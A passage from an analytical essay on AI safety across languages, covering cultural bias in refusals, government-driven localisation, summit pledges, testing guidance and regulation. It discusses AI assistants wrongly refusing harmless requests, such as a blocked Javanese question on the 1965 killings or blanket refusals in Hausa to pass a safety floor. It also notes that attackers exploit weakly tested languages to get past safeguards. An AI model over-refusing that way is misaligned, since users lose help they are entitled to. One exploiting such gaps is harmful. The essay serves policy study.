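All the standards above assume that someone has already sorted requests into harmful and harmless. If English speakers did the sorting, equal refusal rates could mean that the assistant applies English speakers' norms to everyone. A developer could therefore meet every standard in Arabic or Javanese and still treat speakers of those languages unfairly.

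Lucas and colleagues argue that safety policies often reflect Western legal and corporate concerns. A system built on them may mistake a question about religious practice for extremism, or a discussion of colonial violence for hate speech. Models may also express Western opinions to users elsewhere, as Pourdavood's results for Claude suggest. Applying the same judgements in every country does not make a company neutral if those judgements reflect Western concerns.

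In *Epistemic Injustice in Generative AI*, Kay, Kasirzadeh and Mohamed (2024) connect this to the philosopher Miranda Fricker's idea of epistemic injustice, which covers wrongs people suffer as knowers. In one form, listeners disbelieve someone because of prejudice. In another, a society lacks the concepts to make sense of some people's experience. Kay and colleagues argue that AI can have a similar gap. Their example is an image generator that showed Aztec warriors, Japanese warriors and other historical groups all grinning at the camera, as modern Americans might in a selfie.

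Local norms can also be unjust, which is a problem for the natural remedy of adapting the assistant to each place. An assistant that followed majority opinion might tell a parent like the one in Piper's test to reject a gay son. The son would suffer much of the harm, though he didn't ask the question and never agreed to the local norm.

Adaptation can also spread one side's version of the facts. Kay and colleagues describe a study by Kazenwadel and Steinert, who asked the now outdated GPT-3.5 how many people had died in particular airstrikes. It gave lower numbers on average in Turkish than in Northern Kurdish for a Turkish strike on alleged Kurdish militants, and lower numbers in Hebrew than in Arabic for Israeli strikes. Kay and colleagues call this an access injustice, because people get different information depending on their language.

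This could happen without anyone at OpenAI being prejudiced, so it fits Fricker's original idea only loosely. But the number of dead does not depend on the language of the question. A Turkish speaker who gets the lower number is less able to judge what the Turkish government did, even if that number matches what most Turkish speakers believe.

Language is also a poor guide to what a person wants. Arabic speakers live under many governments, and some live in Paris or Detroit. An assistant that gives all of them the average Arabic speaker's view of abortion treats each of them as a typical member of a group. Asking users about their circumstances, or letting them say what matters to them, would be more respectful than inferring these things from their language.

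### When governments want the adaptation

Some requests for local adaptation come from governments. OpenAI's *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026) sets limits on what the company will change. It says that OpenAI will not allow its models to enable persecution or mass surveillance in any country, and that localisation of consumer products such as ChatGPT may change the language or tone of an answer but not the substance or balance of the facts. It also says that if the law requires OpenAI to leave something out, the answer will tell the user what type of information is missing and why.

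On the same day, *OpenAI in talks with Abu Dhabi's G42 to create specialized ChatGPT version* (Albergotti, 2026) reported a difficult case. OpenAI was working with G42, an AI company chaired by the brother of the United Arab Emirates' president, on a version of ChatGPT for the country's government. This version would be fluent in the local Arabic dialect and might restrict some content. An unnamed person who had worked on the project said the UAE hoped it would follow the monarchy's political line. The details were not settled, and OpenAI planned to keep offering the global version there, subject to local law.

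A single project can include both fluency in the dialect, which would help Emiratis, and a political line, which would serve their rulers, so calling it "local adaptation" doesn't settle whether it is fair. OpenAI lists its promise about facts among its commitments for products it offers directly to consumers, so the promise may not cover a version made for a government.

Telling users about an omission is much better than hiding it. Someone who learns that the law blocks an answer about gay rights at least knows there is more to find out. But they still don't have the answer, and the people who most need it may be the least able to look elsewhere safely. A company could refuse to operate under such a law, but then everyone in the country would lose the assistant's help with everything else, including medicine and schoolwork. Staying seems defensible if the omissions are few and visible,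 but it is much harder to defend if the assistant argues the government's case without saying so.

OpenAI's distinction between tone and substance is also less clear than it sounds, because a warmer tone alone could make the same business plan seem better in Hindi than in Russian.

### Who should decide what counts as harm?

Lucas and colleagues propose universal standards for grave harms, such as child sexual abuse material and weapons instructions. Affected communities would define local harms, such as caste slurs in South Asia, which developers in California may not recognise. Measuring wrongful refusals against each community's own policy would discourage rules that suppress legitimate speech.

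This proposal is a sensible starting point, because almost nobody objects to a universal rule against helping bomb-makers, but its examples are easy ones. Some people consider blasphemy, advice about abortion and support for a gay teenager grave harms, while others consider them basic freedoms. The proposal doesn't specify who decides which list these belong on.

It is also unclear who speaks for a community. A vote among speakers of a language could leave caste slurs off the list if the people who use them outnumber the people they target. The common insult in ADL's Persian test raised a similar problem. The targets of an insult can usually explain its harm better than the people who find it normal. But targets can disagree, and a group can claim to be a target in order to silence its critics.

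None of the other candidates can settle everything either. Companies can apply a rule consistently, but nobody elected them, and most of their safety work is in English. Governments can make law, and some answer to voters, but others are the main threat to the people asking the questions. Individual users know what they want, so they should have the most say over tone and taste, but they shouldn't decide alone whether an assistant may help them hurt someone else.

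It therefore makes sense to let different people decide different questions. Casualty figures and drug doses should not change with anyone's preferences, and a local community should be able to add protection against abuse that outsiders miss. Withholding information from adults about their own health, rights or history should require a much stronger justification. This won't satisfy someone who sincerely regards blasphemy as abuse, but it puts the burden of proof on whoever wants an answer withheld.

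A student might ask in Javanese about the mass killings in Indonesia in 1965 and 1966, a part of the country's history that Lucas and colleagues describe as suppressed. A filter built on English speakers' assumptions might block the question because it mentions ethnic violence, and a government might want it blocked for political reasons. Either way, the student gets no answer and may have no way to tell why. Javanese speakers can help a great deal because they know, for example, which words still incite violence and which only describe it.

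Consulting Javanese speakers once would not be enough, however. Shorten and Morales-Gálvez hold that people are dominated when others can interfere with them in ways they cannot control, even if the interference happens to be mild. A company could refuse the right requests in Javanese today and change its policy tomorrow. To be free of domination, Javanese speakers would need to know the policy and have some way to challenge it in Javanese.

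## What do developers and governments promise or require?

Leading developers have promised to help test AI in more languages, and industry and government bodies have published advice on testing. The promise is voluntary and sets no target. The EU's AI Act and its code of practice, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act do not require safety tests in any particular language.

### The New Delhi commitments

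In February 2026, India hosted the fourth in a series of international AI summits, where its IT minister announced the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments, two voluntary pledges by AI companies. According to *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (Nolan, 2026), the companies agreed to publish anonymised data on how people use their systems and to strengthen testing in under-represented languages and cultural contexts, especially in the Global South.

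The Indian ministry's description of the language pledge is weaker. In the wording quoted by Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit*, companies and governments work together on "datasets, benchmarks, and expertise" for such testing. A company could fulfil that by paying for a Hausa test without running its own assistant on it, or by running the test and keeping the scores private. The ministry also describes the goal as effectiveness, which doesn't necessarily make an assistant safer. TIME noted that the commitments made no overt mention of earlier summits' efforts on AI risks.

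The Asia Group's *The Big Picture* (2026), a consultancy's account of the summit, names eleven signatories: Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Google, Meta, Amazon, Cohere and the Indian developers Sarvam AI, BharatGen, Gnani AI and Soket. The list may be incomplete, but it includes neither xAI nor any Chinese company. Alibaba therefore seems to have made no such promise, although its small Qwen models refused very few harmful requests in Amharic and Somali.

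The Asia Group's summary gives a deadline only for the pledge on usage data, which is due by the next summit, in Geneva in 2027. If a company's published data showed how many people use its assistant in each language, outsiders could see which widely used languages it has not tested.

The Asia Group expects companies to report progress through channels such as the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, which grew out of the G7 and publishes developers' submissions about their safety practices. Partnership on AI, a non-profit organisation, promises in *Building Momentum* to track what has happened to each summit's commitments. As of early December 2026, no company appears to have published a progress report on the language pledge.

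Some companies have still done relevant work. Anthropic is developing locally relevant tests with three Indian organisations, and it tested Claude Fable 5.1's cultural knowledge in ten Indian languages. The Korea Times' *Korea becomes 4th country to forge AI security alliance with OpenAI* (2026) reports that OpenAI agreed in June 2026 to work with South Korea's AI safety institute on a safety assessment that reflects the Korean language and society. These projects are useful, but Korean has far more training text than the languages where assistants do worst.

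Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who has long warned about AI risks, told Nolan that the existence of any commitments was a good sign and that he hoped they would lead to binding agreements. Such agreements seem unlikely soon, because a White House official said at the summit that the United States totally rejects global governance of AI. In *A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All, for All* (Bhatia, Wisniak and colleagues, 2026), researchers from civil society groups and universities call the language pledge a massive step forward but worry that companies will treat it as a formality.

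### Advice on how to test

The most detailed advice comes from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (Frontier Model Forum, 2026) covers AI help with cyberattacks and with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Since nobody can thoroughly test all of the world's more than 7,000 languages, the Forum suggests dividing them into three tiers.

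| Tier | Languages | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | High-priority languages, chosen by number of speakers, presence of dangerous groups, and variety of scripts and language families | Full |
| 2 | Additional languages | Basic |
| 3 | Low-resource languages | A minimum safety floor and targeted research |

The Forum doesn't say which languages, or how many, belong in each tier, or how safe a model must be to meet the minimum standard. It does recommend including more languages in tests of whether people can deliberately get past safeguards, because an attacker can use a language that few customers speak.

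Its advice on reporting is more concrete. Developers should report results separately for each language and type of harm, and for each dialect or script where that matters, rather than as one combined score. They should also report how often graders disagreed. Before relying on a judge model, they should check it against people in every language and cultural context. If Anthropic followed this advice, it would publish seven rates for Fable 5.1 instead of one.

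The Forum also recommends testing the model and the finished product separately, so a developer can tell whether the model or a filter failed. It wants tests to measure how much a model adds to what someone could already find. A Korean answer about a dangerous chemical matters less if the same information is easy to find on Korean websites, so testers need to know what a web search in each language finds.

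Testing weapons questions in other languages requires graders who know both the language and the science, and few people do. Export controls may prevent a company from showing the questions to foreign experts, and using a translation service could leak dangerous details. These problems partly explain why tests in this area are mostly in English. They are a poor reason not to test questions about medicines or self-harm in other languages, since those tests need no secret material.

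Government safety institutes published guidance in the same month. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, covers tests that a program or another model scores. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026) says it is for outside evaluators and for organisations that assess models for governments and businesses. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* introduces the guidance by noting that companies deploy AI across borders and languages. Comparisons between languages often go wrong in automated scoring. For example, the institutes found that their judge model missed polite refusals in Farsi.

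Shared tests cover few languages so far. AILuminate, a safety test from the industry consortium MLCommons, covers twelve areas of harm in English, French and Chinese, according to the Forum. MLCommons plans to add Hindi, Tamil, Malay, Korean and Japanese. These would improve coverage of Asian languages, but none of the eight current or planned languages is African.

The Forum notes that the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert assessment backed by many governments, identifies multilingual safety as an underdeveloped research area. Bhatia and colleagues cite the report for the point that AI's progress is uneven and especially poor outside English.

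### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them with state-of-the-art methods, including attempts to make them misbehave, but it doesn't specify which languages to test. Companies can sign a code of practice to show that they comply. The code goes into more detail about severe risks such as biological weapons, but it doesn't specify languages either. A regulator could argue that a company isn't using state-of-the-art methods if it tests only in English while knowing that its safeguards fail in Latvian. The company could dispute that interpretation because the duty in the Act is general.

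The Act is more specific about documentation. Companies that sell high-risk systems, such as software for screening job applicants, must give regulators documents in an official EU language they understand. The data used to develop these systems must also suit the place where the systems will be used, which is the closest the Act comes to requiring tests in the local language. A general assistant that answers a parent's question about paracetamol would not normally count as high-risk.

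California's SB 53 requires developers of the most advanced models to publish a list of the languages each new model supports, but not to test safety in those languages. Large developers must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, defined as risks that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, similarly requires safety plans and incident reports but doesn't specify any languages for testing.

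These laws were written mainly to prevent disasters, so they would do little about a model that recommends the wrong dose of paracetamol, even in English. Testing how a model answers a weapons question in Swahili fits their purpose, but the developer decides whether to run that test.

### What 207 studies can support

In a position paper at ICML 2026, a leading machine-learning conference, Lucas and colleagues say they want regulators to require safety results by language for any widely used AI system. They found that only 18 of the 207 studies they reviewed tested low-resource languages in a meaningful way. They searched only for publications in English, so they may have missed work by researchers who speak those languages.

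Lucas and colleagues' main technical claim is that reward models pick the better of two answers only 49% to 50% of the time in low-resource languages, which is no better than chance. If so, training a model to score well with a reward model would teach it almost nothing about safety in those languages. They conclude that developers can't fix the problem after a model has been trained on raw text and have to build safety in earlier.

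The figure comes mainly from Shen and colleagues' 2024 experiments, and Lucas and colleagues call for others to replicate it in more languages. Even if it is correct, their conclusion is too strong, because Miao and colleagues made Llama 3.1 8B much safer in Swahili by training it further on example answers, which doesn't require a reward model.

An experiment in the position paper also suggests that later training can remove most of the gap between dialects. Lucas and colleagues tested 20 models as safety filters on 50 dialects of English. On average, the filters classified 82.8% of texts correctly in standard American English and 67.1% in the dialects. Training on dialect examples reduced the overall gap to 0.2 percentage points or less. The filters still missed harmful text about six points more often in six of the dialects, and Lucas and colleagues take this as evidence that later training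 can't fully make up for missing raw text. They may be right, but the reduction in the overall gap is the larger result.

Some of the paper's examples also need checking. It opens with the claim that GPT-5 produced ethnic slurs in Javanese, but it cites a 2024 study that predates GPT-5, and it later attributes much the same behaviour to GPT-4. A regulator who relied on this example would be describing a model that OpenAI replaced long ago.

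Lucas and colleagues make three proposals:

- Developers should teach models what counts as harm, and what counts as legitimate discussion, during the first stage of training.
- Affected communities should help to define harm.
- Developers should report two rates together for each language: how often attacks on the safeguards succeed, and how often the model refuses harmless requests.

The evidence cited for the first proposal is a 78% to 89% reduction in harmful answers from Aya, a 2024 model. But Aya's developers seem to have used the method during instruction training, so the result is better evidence for using it in later training than in earlier training. The third proposal doesn't depend on the disputed claim about reward models, because a government could require both rates whatever causes the gaps.

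### Moderation rules and censorship

Lucas and colleagues warn that governments can exploit unreliable safeguards. They cite Freedom House, an American organisation that monitors civil liberties, which in 2023 counted at least 22 countries that require online platforms to use automated moderation. In some of these countries, the rules target speech the government dislikes.

A filter that often blocks harmless Javanese text makes this easier, because the company can blame the filter and the government can deny any involvement.

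The 22 countries regulate social media, where filters sort what people post, and Lucas and colleagues acknowledge that assistants are a different case. But assistants also use filters, and a law requiring them to block harmful requests in every language could have the same effect. A company that faces fines only for unsafe answers will refuse too many requests, especially in languages where it can't easily tell harmful requests from harmless ones. Any legal duty to prevent harm in a language should therefore come with a limit on wrongful refusals.

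### Publishing results by language

Testing each language with fluent speakers is the cheapest way to find out who gets worse service. Suppose a company tests 40 languages with 1,000 requests each, and two fluent speakers each spend two minutes reviewing every answer. The review would take about 2,700 hours and cost roughly $107,000 at $40 an hour. A large developer could easily afford that. A university group that releases a free model might not, and small open models have some of the largest gaps between languages. Public institutes could pay for shared tests that these groups could use for free.

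Outsiders can check a commercial assistant's results by sending it their own requests. Bhatia and colleagues want companies to promise not to threaten researchers who do this in good faith, as many already do for people who look for security flaws. Some companies give researchers special access, but those companies then choose who examines them.

A company could improve its test results without improving its assistant. It could test Danish and leave out Hausa, which a regulator could prevent by requiring results for every language with more than, say, a million users. OpenAI evidently has the figures to apply such a rule, since it already ranks languages above that size. A company could also train on a public test until the model had effectively memorised the answers. Secret questions that change regularly would help with this. Finally, it could use a judge model that accepts any answer with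 a warning at the top, and human checks in each language would help with that.

Publication has a drawback, because attackers can use a table of weak languages to choose which one to try. They can already find those languages with translation software, but a parent who relies on the assistant has no practical way to test it. A reasonable compromise is to give the company a few months to fix a serious weakness before it has to publish, as security researchers often do with software flaws. For tests about weapons, the Forum suggests publishing methods and overall results but keeping the questions private.

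### A minimum safety floor

A floor would require an assistant to meet a fixed standard in each language, such as giving unsafe answers to at most 5% of harmful requests. The developer would pay for the extra training and testing. Safety institutes could check compliance, and they can find fluent experts in their own countries' languages more easily than most companies can.

An assistant could easily pass a small test without meeting the floor. One that gives unsafe answers to 7% of harmful requests overall still has about a 29% chance of passing a test of 100 requests. A company that tried three different sets of 100 and reported only the best result would pass about 64% of the time. An outside body should therefore choose the requests, use far more than 100, and count every attempt.

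A company could also meet the floor by refusing nearly every request in Hausa, or avoid it by removing Hausa from its list of supported languages while the assistant kept answering in Hausa. If the floor applied only to listed languages, California's requirement to list supported languages would make this worse, because companies could reduce their legal risk by listing fewer languages. The floor should apply to any language in which an assistant has many users, whether or not the company officially supports it.

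### Warnings in poorly tested languages

Lucas and colleagues suggest that when an assistant can't meet a safety standard in a language, its developer should say so in the model card, a document that describes the model. That would help a company choosing a model for a Swahili health app. But a parent using the app is unlikely to read the model card, so the app itself would have to display the warning in Swahili.

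Warnings cost companies very little, and anyone who speaks the language can check whether one appears. But they shift much of the burden to users, who have to look elsewhere for an answer and may have no other source.

The obvious way to game this rule is to put the same vague warning on every language except English. That would protect the company from blame, but users would learn nothing, because they would see the same warning whether the assistant worked well or badly in their language. A useful warning would be specific, for example that the assistant often gets medicine doses wrong in Hausa. A company would have to test doses in Hausa before it could write that, so warnings can't replace testing.

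### Local participation in defining harm

Some harms are hard for outsiders to notice. Bhatia and colleagues point out that a health test translated from English may hardly mention tuberculosis, which is common in India. Microsoft and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, built a test called Samiksha with Indian community health workers, who knew what words patients use and how long an answer they want. The Forum describes a Singapore government exercise in which more than 350 people from nine Asian countries got models to produce over 1,000 stereotypes in regional languages.

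Companies or governments should pay for this work, including people's time. Otherwise speakers will subsidise companies that serve their languages badly. Payment also raises the question of who owns the results. Lucas and colleagues suggest that communities should share in the benefits and be able to allow research on their language data while forbidding commercial use. They cite Te Hiku Media, a Māori organisation in New Zealand that kept control of its language recordings.

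Participants are best placed to judge whether a consultation was genuine, provided the company tells them what it changed and why. Bhatia and colleagues find that companies usually consult outsiders only occasionally, often as an afterthought. A company could also invite people who will approve its existing plans.

Governments could manipulate consultations more dangerously by sending loyal groups to speak for a community and declare criticism of the government a local harm. Publishing the lists of local harms would make this easier to detect, as would asking people outside the consultation, including exiles and minorities, to count how many legitimate questions the assistant refuses under the new rules.
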